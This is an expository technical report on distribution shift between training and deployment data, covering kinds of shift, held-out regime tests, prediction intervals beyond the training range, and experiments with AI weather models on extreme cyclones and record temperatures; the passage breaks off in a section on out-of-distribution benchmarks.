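# Distribution shift between training and deployment data: testing, subgroup validation and prediction intervals for extreme inputs

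## What distribution shift is and why an ordinary test score misses it

A supervised machine-learning model is a rule fitted to past examples and used to predict outcomes that are not yet known. Each example pairs an input X (a day's weather, a chest X-ray) with an outcome Y (the output of a power plant, a diagnosis). The usual theory assumes that the past examples and the later cases come from the same probability distribution. Distribution shift, or dataset shift, occurs when they come from different distributions.

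The training data and the ordinary held-out test data come from the training distribution, P. The cases on which people use the model come from the deployment distribution, Q. P and Q often differ in engineering, and *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) gives some examples. A plant schedules its output for a heatwave hotter than any day in its operating record. A maintenance planner relies on a remaining-life estimate for an engine with a fault that no training engine had. Someone calibrates a low-cost air-quality sensor over the summer and then uses it through the winter. The heatwave, the new fault and the winter are each a regime, a set of conditions under which data arise. The shift variable is the measurable quantity along which deployment departs from training, such as temperature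 or calendar date.

### The kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y factors in two ways: P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y∣X) = P(Y) P(X∣Y). Three of the standard kinds of shift come from changing one factor in a pair and holding the other fixed. For subpopulation shift, the data are modeled as a mixture of K groups whose shares change from α₁, …, αₖ to β₁, …, βₖ. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) presents the formulas together in a similar way.

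| Kind of shift | Training | Deployment | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) P(Y∣X) | Q(X) P(Y∣X) | The outcome, given the input |
| Label shift | P(Y) P(X∣Y) | Q(Y) P(X∣Y) | The input, given the outcome |
| Conditional shift (concept drift) | P(X) P(Y∣X) | P(X) Q(Y∣X) | The mix of inputs |
| Subpopulation shift | α₁P₁ + … + αₖPₖ | β₁P₁ + … + βₖPₖ | The distribution within each group |

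*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates covariate shift with a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for a given image stays the same.

The standard example of label shift, from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018), is a hypothetical pneumonia classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of the patients in its training set have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, so P(X∣Y) has not changed, but a larger share of patients have it. The true rate may well be above 5%, because a classifier trained when the disease was rare will tend to label doubtful cases healthy.

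Conditional shift is a change in what the input implies about the outcome. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the examples of job titles, diagnostic criteria for mental illness, and the names Americans give to soft drinks, which vary by region. In the worst case, if every "yes" became a "no" while the inputs stayed the same, a perfect model would get every case wrong.

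Subpopulation shift happens when, for example, a model trained at a clinic with mostly young patients is used at one with mostly old patients. Groups can have very unequal shares of the training data. In a chest X-ray collection that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) assembled from several sites for *Change is Hard*, the largest group supplies 88.5% of the training images and the smallest 0.2%. Their framework also includes groups that are absent from the training data but present in deployment. They call this case attribute generalization, and it is by far the hardest.

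These categories are assumptions about what stays the same, and one event can fit more than one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 5% of everyone else does. By Bayes' rule, at a prevalence of 0.1% the probability of pneumonia given a cough is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.04995), or about 1.6%. At a prevalence of 5% it is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0475), or about 46%. This is label shift because P(Y) changed while P(X∣Y) did not. P(Y∣X) changed as a result, but covariate shift assumes it is fixed, so an analyst who assumed covariate shift would keep using 1.6% after the prevalence rose. Lipton and colleagues consider label shift the natural assumption when the outcome causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) adds that both assumptions can hold at once, for instance when the input completely determines the outcome.

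### Support, and the line between soft and hard shift

How much anyone can do about a shift depends more on whether the training data cover the new cases than on what the shift is called. The support of a distribution is the region of inputs to which it gives non-zero probability. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, define it exactly as the set of points whose every open neighbourhood has positive probability. In a soft shift, deployment inputs follow a different distribution but still overlap the training inputs. In a hard shift, they fall in a region where the training data have few or no examples.

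The density ratio makes the difference quantitative. Write p(x) and q(x) for the densities of the inputs in training and deployment. Then

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

is how much more likely an input is in deployment than in training. Under covariate shift, and provided that the training support contains the deployment support, the expected loss in deployment equals the training-distribution average of w(X) times the loss. Old data can therefore stand in for new data after reweighting. In one soft shift that Lawal and colleagues constructed, the ratio is proportional to exp(1.5z), where z is the shift variable in standard deviations from its mean. With temperature as the shift variable, a day two standard deviations hotter than average counts e³ ≈ 20 times as much as an average day, and a day equally far on the cold side about a twentieth as much. Such weights cost precision, because a few hot days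 now carry most of the estimate, but they are finite and the method works.

The weights can grow very large as the overlap between P and Q shrinks. Let A be the set of days hotter than 40 °C, and suppose that 10% of deployment days fall in A. The average of w over the training days in A is Q(A) / P(A). If 1% of training days are that hot, the average weight is 10. If one in 100,000 is, it is 10,000. As P(A) goes to zero, the ratio grows without bound, and if P(A) is zero, there are no hot training days to weight. Lipton and colleagues call prediction under an arbitrary shift impossible in general because P and Q might not share support.

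Chen and Xia also point out that the training distribution defines P(Y∣X = x) only on its own support. Any value is equally valid outside that support, so when deployment inputs fall outside it, the average difference between the old and new input–outcome relations over those inputs is arbitrary. For example, if the training data contain no 45 °C days, the question of whether the relation has changed for such days has no answer. Their measure avoids this problem by pairing each training input with nearby deployment inputs and comparing their outcomes, which requires labelled data from both training and deployment.

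Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, note that the support of the training data is often unknown and hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions, so the border between soft and hard shifts is blurred in practice. A hard shift also may not show in the inputs. In the air-quality data that Lawal and colleagues used, at most 1.6% of winter readings fall outside the earlier range on any single feature, but cold weather and an ageing sensor change how a reading converts to carbon monoxide. Every density ratio looks harmless there, and reweighting the inputs doesn't help because the problem is in P(Y∣X).

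### What a random split measures

The ordinary way to test a model is to shuffle the available records, fit the model on perhaps 70% of them and score it on the rest. Shuffling gives every record the same chance of ending up in the test set, so training and test points are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Lawal and colleagues stress that this holds by construction. It would therefore hold even if all the records came from one mild summer.

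The score on the held-out part estimates the model's expected loss under P, which helps expose a model that has merely memorised its examples. But this expected loss gives no weight to inputs outside the support of P, and it weights the inputs inside by how common they were in training. A model might be right 98% of the time in a group making up 95% of the data and 60% of the time in the remaining 5%. Its accuracy on a random split would be about 96%. If the two groups were equally common in deployment, its accuracy would fall to 79%, with no change to the model or to either group. If the smaller group had been missing from the records altogether, the test accuracy would have been 98%, with no sign that a second group existed.

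Collecting more records in the same way narrows the error bar around the loss under P but does not change the gap between that loss and the loss under Q.

### Two functions that fit equally well

No learning method can get around this limit, because the data lack the information needed to do so. Let S be the training support, and let f and g be two functions that agree everywhere on S but differ at some point x outside it. Suppose f gives the true outcomes in one world and g gives them in another. Training and held-out test inputs both come from S, where f and g agree, so the data have the same distribution in both worlds. The output of any procedure applied to those data, such as a neural network, cross-validation or a statistical test, therefore has the same distribution in both worlds too. But the correct answers at x differ by |f(x) − g(x)|, so any single prediction must be off by at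 least half that amount in at least one world. A procedure that certified a smaller error at x would be wrong in at least one of them.

Nothing in the argument limits the gap. To make it larger, choose a g that bends away more sharply beyond the edge of S.

*Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) reports this behaviour in networks trained on air-quality measurements. Shen and Meinshausen trained networks to predict one pollutant from another, using only the quarter of the observations with the lowest predictor values, and refitted each network ten times from different random starting weights. The fits agreed closely inside the training range. Beyond it, where the networks had no data to learn from, the predictions of ordinary regression networks spread across the whole plot, and spread more widely the more layers the network had. Other model families also extrapolate without data from the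 new region, but they disagree in more predictable ways. Past the last training value, a tree ensemble typically predicts a constant, while a linear model continues its line.

A similar argument applies inside the support. However many winter sensor readings an analyst has, they cannot show whether the sensor's conversion has drifted without matching reference measurements, because the same readings and summer records can occur either way. Unlabelled inputs can reveal that the input distribution has changed, but they cannot show on their own that the relation between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same.

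### What can fill the gap

Something from outside the training data has to separate f from g. One candidate is an assumption about the function. Shen and Meinshausen measure how much a given assumption buys by the largest disagreement, within a distance δ of the support, between two permitted functions that agree on it:

- For linear functions the disagreement is 0, because enough points on a line fix the whole line.
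- For functions that change by at most L per unit of input (Lipschitz functions) it is 2Lδ. From the nearest supported point one function can climb by Lδ while its rival falls by Lδ.
- For functions known only to be monotone it is infinite, because beyond the edge the function may rise as steeply as it likes.

If an engineer knows that a plant's output changes by no more than 3 megawatts per degree, then four degrees past the record the candidate models can differ by up to 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 megawatts. That may be good enough for planning. Knowing only that output falls as the temperature rises gives no lower limit on output.

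Pfister and Bühlmann sort the assumptions available for extrapolation into three groups: a parametric form that holds everywhere, a constraint such as smoothness or periodicity that carries over from the support, and a known mechanism. A known mechanism can allow extrapolation very far from the data. Physicists, for example, measure the gravitational constant in a laboratory and use it to work out the energy a rocket launch needs. When a drug trial on adults is used to answer a question about infants, the mechanism is only partly understood, and the trial data alone cannot provide the answer. Pfister and Bühlmann's own proposal is a constraint. They assume that the function's slope outside the support stays within the extremes seen inside it. If a function equals 20 at the edge of the data and its slope has been between 1 and 3 up to that point, then four units further on it lies between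 24 and 32. If the slope rises above 3 just past the edge, the bounds fail, and the training data would give no warning. In image recognition, the corresponding assumption is that some part of the input survives the change. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) gives the example of cow pictures, where extrapolation fails if the shift alters the animal beyond recognition.

New labels are the more dependable remedy. Measuring the outcome at x rules out f or g there, up to noise, and adds x to the region the data cover. Collecting new labels takes time and money, or means waiting for the heatwave.

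The remaining option is to abstain from predicting for inputs that neither the data nor a defensible assumption covers. This avoids predictions that the data cannot support, but someone must then decide those cases by other means.

### Prediction intervals and coverage

A prediction interval is a range C(x) = [l(x), u(x)] meant to contain the true outcome with a stated probability 1 − α, such as 95%. Its coverage is the share of cases in which it does so, Pr(Y ∈ C(X)), which depends on whether the cases come from P or from Q. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) tested intervals built for 90% coverage on a dataset of 1,503 noise readings from aerofoils. Averaged over 5,000 random partitions, coverage was 90.2% on an ordinary test set and 82.2% on one resampled to create a soft shift. Weighted conformal prediction, using the true density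 ratio for the weights, raised coverage on the shifted set to 90.8%, though coverage varied more between partitions. Under a hard shift without overlap, the two-function argument applies again. An interval that has 95% coverage at x whether the true function is f or g must contain both f(x) and g(x) at least 90% of the time. It must therefore usually be at least as wide as the gap between them, and if no assumption limits that gap, the interval must be unbounded. Coverage therefore means little without the width, since an unbounded interval always contains the outcome but amounts to abstaining.

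The rest of this report first covers work done before deployment: building tests from conditions held out of training, the results of public benchmarks built the same way, and validating each subgroup. It then covers how to make prediction intervals widen for extreme inputs and how reliable those intervals have been beyond the training range. After that, it covers how to detect shift once the model is in use, first in single inputs and then in whole batches. Language models and agents are covered separately because their training data are unknown.

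## Building a test from conditions held out of training

An analyst can use existing records to test how a model behaves in a regime missing from its training data, which a random split cannot show. The analyst sets one regime aside, fits the model to the remaining records, and compares its predictions for the held-out regime with the recorded outcomes.

### The procedure

1. List the ways in which deployment will differ from the records: later dates, other sites, hotter days, faults that no machine has yet had. Operators often know these better than whoever fits the model.
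2. For each difference, choose a shift variable that the records contain. It does not have to be one of the model's inputs. Calendar time, for example, can stand for the slow ageing of a sensor.
3. Cut the data along that variable: at a date, between sites or machines, or at a threshold on an extreme value.
4. Train the model again from scratch without the held-out regime. Repeat every step that learns from data, including the scaling of the inputs and the choice of settings.
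5. Score the new model on the held-out regime, and also on a random sample kept back from the regime it did train on. Both scores then belong to the same fitted model, so a difference in training cannot explain the gap between them.

Five of the cuts that Lawal and colleagues made in their engineering datasets show the range of possibilities:

| Shift variable | Training side | Held-out side | Held-out rows |
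|---|---|---|---|
| Curing age of concrete | Up to 28 days | Over 28 days | 281 |
| Air temperature at a power plant | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% of hours | 2,388 |
| Speed of a ship | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots | 2,652 |
| Fault type in jet engines | Compressor faults | Compressor and fan faults | 24,720 |
| Date of an air-quality reading | Before 1 December 2004 | From 1 December 2004 | 2,573 |

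A split by site or machine must keep all of one unit's records together, in either the training set or the test set. Successive readings from one jet engine are nearly alike, so if they fall in both sets, a model can score well on an engine that was already in its training data. A later section gives the size of this effect on prediction intervals.

The held-out regime should lie about as far from the training data as deployment will. Suppose a power plant's records stop at 38 °C and its operators want predictions for 42 °C. If they train a model only on records up to 34 °C and test it on the rest, they can measure its error up to four degrees past the training data, whereas a cutoff of 37 °C would test one degree at most. A plot of the error against the distance past 34 °C shows how quickly the predictions get worse. The operators will then normally refit the model to all their records,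 so the test evaluates their way of building models rather than the final model. Applying the result to 42 °C also assumes that the plant behaves past 38 °C much as it did past 34 °C. The existing records can't reveal, for example, the effect of a safety valve that opens at 40 °C.

### Random, soft and hard splits

A hard split makes the held-out cases unusual and also removes all similar cases from the training set. Lawal and colleagues separate these two effects by adding a soft split between the random split and the hard one.

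Let z be the shift variable v in standard deviations from its mean over the full dataset. Each record goes to the training side with probability

π(v) = σ(−kz), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)),

and otherwise to the deployment side. With k = 1.5, the value Lawal and colleagues use, the chance of landing in the training set falls steadily along the shift variable:

| z | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
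| Chance of going to training | 95% | 82% | 50% | 18% | 5% |

This selection rule is the source of the density ratio exp(1.5z) mentioned earlier. If m(x) is the density of the inputs in the whole dataset, the training density p(x) is proportional to m(x)π(v) and the deployment density q(x) to m(x)(1 − π(v)). The factor m(x) cancels, which leaves

w(x) = q(x) / p(x) ∝ (1 − π(v)) / π(v) = exp(kz).

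In real deployments the analyst has to estimate this ratio. Here the analyst knows it exactly, up to a constant, and can therefore tell whether a reweighting method fails because its weights are wrong or for some other reason. The selection also leaves P(Y∣X) unchanged, provided that v is among the inputs. In the air-quality data v is the date, which is not an input, so even the soft split can change P(Y∣X).

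The constant k sets the severity of the shift. At k = 0 the split is random, and every record has an even chance of landing on either side. As k grows, the split approaches a hard cut at the mean. One way to choose k is by how much information about deployment remains in the training data. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is the number of equally weighted records that would give roughly the same precision as the weighted ones. If z is normally distributed, it is a fraction 1 / (2e^(k²/2) − 1) of the training records: 44% for k = 1, 19% for k = 1.5 and 7% for k = 2. At k = 1.5, an estimate of deployment loss from 1,000 training records is therefore about as precise as one from 190 equally weighted records.

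Some shifts, such as the appearance of a new type of fault, can't be measured on a numeric scale. For the jet engines, Lawal and colleagues built the soft split by adding a random 20% of the engines from the two-fault set to the single-fault training engines, so the new fault appeared in training, but rarely. The hard split left those engines out of training.

If a model does badly on the soft split, it has trouble with inputs that are merely rare, and adding more of them or reweighting the training data may help. If it does well on the soft split but fails the hard one, the cause is more likely to be that the training data has no examples from that regime, which reweighting cannot fix.

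### Retraining a weather model without strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) used this procedure on a large scale in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They call a weather event a gray swan if it is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. They tested whether a model could forecast the strongest tropical cyclones when its training data included only weak ones.

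Their model was FourCastNet, a neural network from the chip company NVIDIA that uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in produces a forecast for several days. The training data cover 1979 to 2015 and come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The shift variable was the lowest sea-level pressure in the tropics, because stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres.

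Sun and colleagues prepared five training sets:

| Training set | Samples removed |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| noTC | All with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere between 30°S and 30°N |
| Rand | As many as in noTC, at random, but none with a pressure below 988 hPa |
| noWP | Those with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |
| noNA | Those with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

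The noTC set leaves out a quarter of the samples, including nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 on the five-step hurricane scale. Sun and colleagues also removed the two samples before each of these strong cyclones. One stage of FourCastNet's training uses the two time steps that follow each sample, so a sample from twelve hours earlier would have had a strong cyclone as its target. They could not start from the published model because it had already learned from the strong storms. They trained five networks on each set from different random starting weights, 25 in all, and each took about a week on four processors.

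Sun and colleagues tested the five networks on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, their criterion for Category 5. For each storm, they ran the networks from 51 slightly different starting states.

When Hurricane Lee intensified rapidly in September 2023, for example, its pressure fell to about 960 hPa in ERA5, according to a shorter account of the work by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues. Almost all of the 255 forecasts from the Full and Rand networks went below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the noTC networks showed the storm weakening at first and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster using the noTC networks would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and seen nothing in the output to suggest an error.

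The results for the other storms were similar. When the forecasts began a day before the pressure reached 988 hPa, the noTC networks reproduced the intensification for about a day. The predicted intensification then slowed sharply, and the typical forecast barely went below 980 hPa. When the forecasts began with a storm already stronger than anything in the training set, the networks predicted that it would weaken towards the range covered by their training data. A few of the noTC runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

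The usual scores showed none of this. The Full, Rand and noTC networks had similar skill on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 cyclones, and noTC predicted the tracks of the strong cyclones about as well as Full did. Strong winds far from a storm largely determine its track, and those winds are not rare. A test of a cyclone model therefore has to score intensity if warnings depend on it.

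The networks trained without the strong storms of one ocean basin did much better. When tested on Category 5 storms from the basin whose strong storms they had not seen, noWP and noNA forecast intensification every time and often predicted pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, noWP did about as well as Full. The networks had learned something from strong cyclones elsewhere that carried over to the new basin, although Sun and colleagues note that location is implicit in the inputs and might have prevented this transfer.

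Whether training and test data share a mechanism seems to matter more than whether their values are similar. The noTC set still contained many pressures below 988 hPa from mid-latitude storms, but these did not help with the held-out cyclones. Heat released by rising moist air drives tropical cyclones, while temperature contrasts between air masses drive mid-latitude storms, and low pressure is much more closely linked to strong wind in the tropics. The held-out cyclones therefore had pressures within the range of the training data, but combinations of variables outside it.

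Sun and colleagues tested one model on one kind of extreme. They expect other models that learn the same way to share the limit, but they say other extremes, such as heatwaves, need their own controlled experiments.

### Why the control must match in size

Without the Rand networks, the experiment would have had an obvious alternative explanation. The noTC networks had a quarter less data than Full, and a network with less data may simply be worse. Write L for the error on the Category 5 storms. The difference between noTC and Full splits into two parts:

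L(noTC) − L(Full) = [L(noTC) − L(Rand)] + [L(Rand) − L(Full)].

The bracket on the right shows how much performance drops from having fewer samples. The other shows how much it drops from leaving out strong cyclones when the number of samples is the same. Rand performed about as well as Full, so the missing cyclones caused almost all of the difference.

The control set needs as much care as the set with the storms removed. Strong storms cluster in certain months, and removing them changes the seasonal mix of the training data, so Sun and colleagues gave Rand the same seasonal distribution as noTC. They also kept every strong cyclone in Rand, so it had as many examples of them as Full, and only ordinary weather became scarcer. Each set also needs several networks trained from different random starts, because two networks trained on identical data can differ, and with one network per set nobody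 could tell such a difference from an effect of the data.

The same comparison takes little compute for small models. Someone who holds out the hottest 10% of a plant's records can refit the model with a random 10% of the cooler records removed instead, still keeping some of the hot records aside for scoring. If the refitted model does as badly on those records as the model trained without any hot records, the problem lies in the model or the measurements, and adding hot days to the training data is unlikely to help.

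### Testing finished models on broken records

Someone who has only the finished model can't retrain it, but can wait for deployment to go beyond the training data and score the model on those cases alone. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* for three neural-network weather models: GraphCast (Google DeepMind), Pangu-Weather (Huawei) and Fuxi (a team from Shanghai). They compared these with HRES, the ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, which solves the equations of atmospheric motion.

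Zhang and colleagues took the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month in every land grid cell outside the Antarctic. They counted any later value beyond these extremes as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead the forecast is made), and all three neural networks had smaller wind errors. On record-breaking events alone, HRES was more accurate for heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time, and the same was true in 2018. The neural networks also forecast fewer records than occurred.

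Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record. They forecast hot records too cool and cold records too warm, as if their predictions were softly capped near the old extreme. The error of HRES hardly changed with the margin for cold records and grew only mildly for heat and wind records.

Forecasts may also be too mild because training for the smallest squared error leads a network to predict the average of the plausible outcomes, which is less extreme than the worst case. This effect should grow with lead time, as the future becomes less certain. Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap between HRES and the neural networks at short lead times, which fits a failure to extrapolate better than it fits averaging.

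### The forecaster's dilemma

Selecting test cases by their outcome, such as scoring only the days on which a record fell, favors models that predict too many extremes. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose the best available forecast for a certain day is 38 °C, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the old record is 41 °C. The temperature will pass the record on about 7% of such days, and on those days it will average 41.9 °C, so the forecast will be 3.9 degrees too low on average. A model that adds 3 degrees to every forecast will be only 0.9 degrees too low on the record days and will score better, although over all days it is 3 degrees too high on average and the original forecast is unbiased.

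So a forecast that is too mild on record days does not by itself show that the model is bad. The error should also grow somewhat with the margin, because a larger margin selects days on which the forecast happened to miss by more. Criticism of the neural networks has to rest on a comparison with HRES, and on showing that HRES did not score better by exaggerating.

Zhang and colleagues made three checks:

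- They reported the errors over all days. A model that exaggerated as a habit would do badly there, and HRES had errors on a scale similar to those of the neural networks.
- They measured precision, the share of forecast records that really occurred, together with recall, the share of actual records that the model forecast. Exaggeration raises recall but lowers precision. For any given recall, HRES had the higher precision.
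- They selected cases by forecast instead of by outcome, keeping those for which both HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted to operational data predicted a record. HRES was again more accurate, though on a much smaller set of cases. This check leaves out every record that one of the two models missed, so it cannot replace the measurement of recall.

The choice of reference data also matters. In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the neural networks against ERA5 but scored HRES against the ECMWF's own operational analysis. This is common practice, but it uses two different standards, so they repeated the comparison with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather and scored all the models against the operational analysis. HRES still performed best. However, the number of wind records for 2020 rose from 53,345 to 338,235, perhaps because the operational analysis has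 a finer resolution and so contains sharper peaks. Most of the additional records come from the change of data source, not the weather. This can happen whenever the threshold comes from one instrument and the test cases from another. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies, recommends starting all models from identical conditions, scoring them against data independent of them all, such as weather station observations, and reporting events inside and outside the training range separately.

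### Records that neural networks did forecast

On 16 April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. According to *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, and the highest total in the country was 259.5 mm, reportedly a national record. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) analysed neural-network forecasts of the storm in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*. As Messori and colleagues summarise the results, GraphCast and AIFS, the ECMWF's own neural-network model, predicted the rainfall up to eight days ahead, although it was roughly twice the regional maximum in the training data.

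Sun and colleagues propose that the models had been trained on storms with similar dynamics in other parts of the world and applied what they learned there to Dubai, which they call translocation. This agrees with the cyclone experiment, in which training on strong storms in one basin helped the model forecast those in another. An event can therefore break every local record and still lie within a global model's training data.

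That complicates the result of Zhang and colleagues, who define records separately for each grid cell and month. A temperature that breaks the April record in one grid cell may be ordinary there in July, or in April a few hundred kilometres to the south, so many of their cases are milder extrapolations than the word "record" suggests. The neural networks still underestimated them, so what a network learns from other places or months evidently does not always transfer. It would be useful to compare the errors for local records that have a close match in the training data with the errors for those that have none.

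The models in these tests are also no longer the newest. In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Leonardo Olivetti, a weather researcher outside the study, calls the three neural networks an "older generation". Each produces a single forecast, whereas newer probabilistic models produce many possible futures, so they are more likely to include a record among them. Some evidence favours the newer models. GenEPS, a generative ensemble, had better probabilistic skill than the ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for a heatwave in northern China in June 2023, although the average forecast of both was too cool in the northeast of the region. Messori and colleagues caution that studies favouring such models often come from the models' developers, do not examine records systematically and mostly lack independent confirmation. Zhang and colleagues expect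 probabilistic models to meet similar limits, since they learn from the same historical data.

In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) tested StormGen, a model that takes the first hours of rainfall in a storm over southeast Texas and generates possible continuations. They withheld 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey in 2017, and set the rule for withholding before generating anything. StormGen then produced 32 continuations of each withheld storm. For a typical one, 34.4% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity.

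StormGen had an easier task than the one FourCastNet failed. Tsao and colleagues instructed it to produce an extreme storm, so it did not have to infer from the opening hours that the storm would become extreme. They also withheld storms based on the combination of duration and intensity, so a withheld storm need not exceed the training data in either one alone. StormGen also tends to make storms too long and too wet. For Harvey, its median continuation put 268 mm of rain on two Houston watersheds in 24 hours, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. By the logic of the forecaster's dilemma, a generator with that tendency will look good on test cases that are all extreme. StormGen's output may be useful for testing flood defences against a wider range of storms, but Tsao and colleagues say its frequencies and magnitudes need calibration before they are used to estimate flood probabilities.

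### How held-out tests go wrong

Testing a model on a category of data left out of training can still measure interpolation. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, held out test materials for models that predict material properties. Each test left out all the materials with a given chemical element, an element from a given row or column of the periodic table, or a given type of crystal structure. A compound of an element absent from the training data may still resemble compounds of neighbouring elements in every feature the model uses. A good score then shows only that the training data covered the test cases, and an analyst who takes it as evidence of extrapolation will trust the model too far.

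A category's name therefore doesn't reliably indicate how hard its cases will be for the model, and neither does the range of a single variable, as the mid-latitude storms in the cyclone experiment showed. A simple precaution is to measure the distance from each held-out case to its nearest training cases, using the inputs that drive the outcome, and compare it with the same distance for ordinary test cases. If the two sets of distances are similar, the held-out test is close to a random split.

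**The held-out cases influence the choice of model.** Suppose an analyst tries 20 versions of a model, each of which fails on 10% of extreme cases, and keeps the one that does best on a held-out set of 40. Each version has a 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 1.5% chance of passing all 40. If the versions fail independently, there is about a 26% chance that at least one of the 20 will pass them all. The analyst would then report no failures for a model that fails on 10% of extreme cases.

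Lawal and colleagues avoid this by choosing all settings using only the training data. They use 80% of it for fitting and 20% for comparing the candidates, and leave the held-out regime alone until the end. But settings that work well on familiar data may not be the right ones for unfamiliar data. Where the records allow, it is better to hold out two regimes, such as one year's heatwaves for choosing between models and another year's for the final score. Once an analyst changes the model in response to the final score, that regime has also become part of the training.

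**There are too few extreme cases.** Suppose that a model meets 40 independent extreme cases and fails on none of them. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)⁴⁰. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives the 95% one-sided upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072.

Even with no failures in 40 cases, the true failure rate could still be about 7%. One failure would raise the upper bound to about 11%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the analyst needs 299 cases without a failure, and few records of extreme events contain that many cases.

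Small tests are much better at revealing failure than at ruling it out. A model that fails on all of 20 cases almost certainly has a true failure rate above 86%, but one that succeeds on all 20 could still have a rate as high as 14%.

The calculation also requires the cases to be independent, and extreme cases seldom are. Each main result of the cyclone experiment is based on 5,100 forecasts from 20 storms. Zhang and colleagues point out that one event can count many times in their benchmark, once in each neighbouring grid cell. A rough correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per event and ρ is the correlation between cases within an event. If the 40 cases above were hourly readings from four heatwaves, ten from each, with a correlation of 0.8, they would be equivalent to 40 / 8.2 ≈ 5 independent cases. The upper bound on the failure rate would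 then be about 45%.

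## What public out-of-distribution benchmarks measure and what they have found

Analysts often turn to public benchmarks when their own records contain no suitable regime to hold out for testing. Researchers have split these datasets so that the test cases come from different conditions than the training cases, and they publish many models' scores. Here, out-of-distribution (OOD) means drawn from the test distribution that the benchmark's builders chose, which may be a second batch of similar photographs or records from a hospital that supplied no training data. A later section covers benchmarks for detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is a different task.

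### New regions and misleading correlations

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) follows an earlier benchmark framework in distinguishing two kinds of shift that can make a test set hard. In a diversity shift, the inputs are new but the process that produces the outcomes stays the same. In a correlation shift, a feature that was correlated with the outcome in training but did not cause it becomes misleading, because the correlation disappears or reverses.

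Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cows from camels. If the cows in its training photographs stand on grass and the camels on sand, it may learn to call any animal on grass a cow. Testing it on animals in snow introduces a diversity shift, because the background z = snow has probability p(z) = 0 in training but q(z) > 0 in the test. Testing it on cows on sand introduces a correlation shift, because sand has positive probability in both training and test, but the probability of a cow given sand has changed.

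A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how much a correlation shift can reduce accuracy. Each case has a shape, which determines its label apart from some noise, and a colour, which agrees with the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in the test. A model that uses only the shape is right about 85% of the time in both, whatever the value of p. A model trained in the ordinary way, by minimising average error on the training examples, also uses the colour. As p rises to 0.98, its accuracy climbs towards 99% on the training data and falls to 14% on the shifted test. In an ordinary held-out set, colour would be related to the label as it is in training, so this model's score would rise there too, and choosing a model by that score would favour the one that does worse after the shift.

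### How the main collections create their shift

ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, was for years the standard test of image classifiers. Researchers built ImageNetV2, a fresh test set, by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure as closely as they could, so the two sets differ only in small, unintended ways. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) note in *Accuracy on the Line* that these differences still changed accuracy substantially. A re-collected set shows how much a score depends on the particular test images, but it doesn't test classifiers under substantially different conditions.

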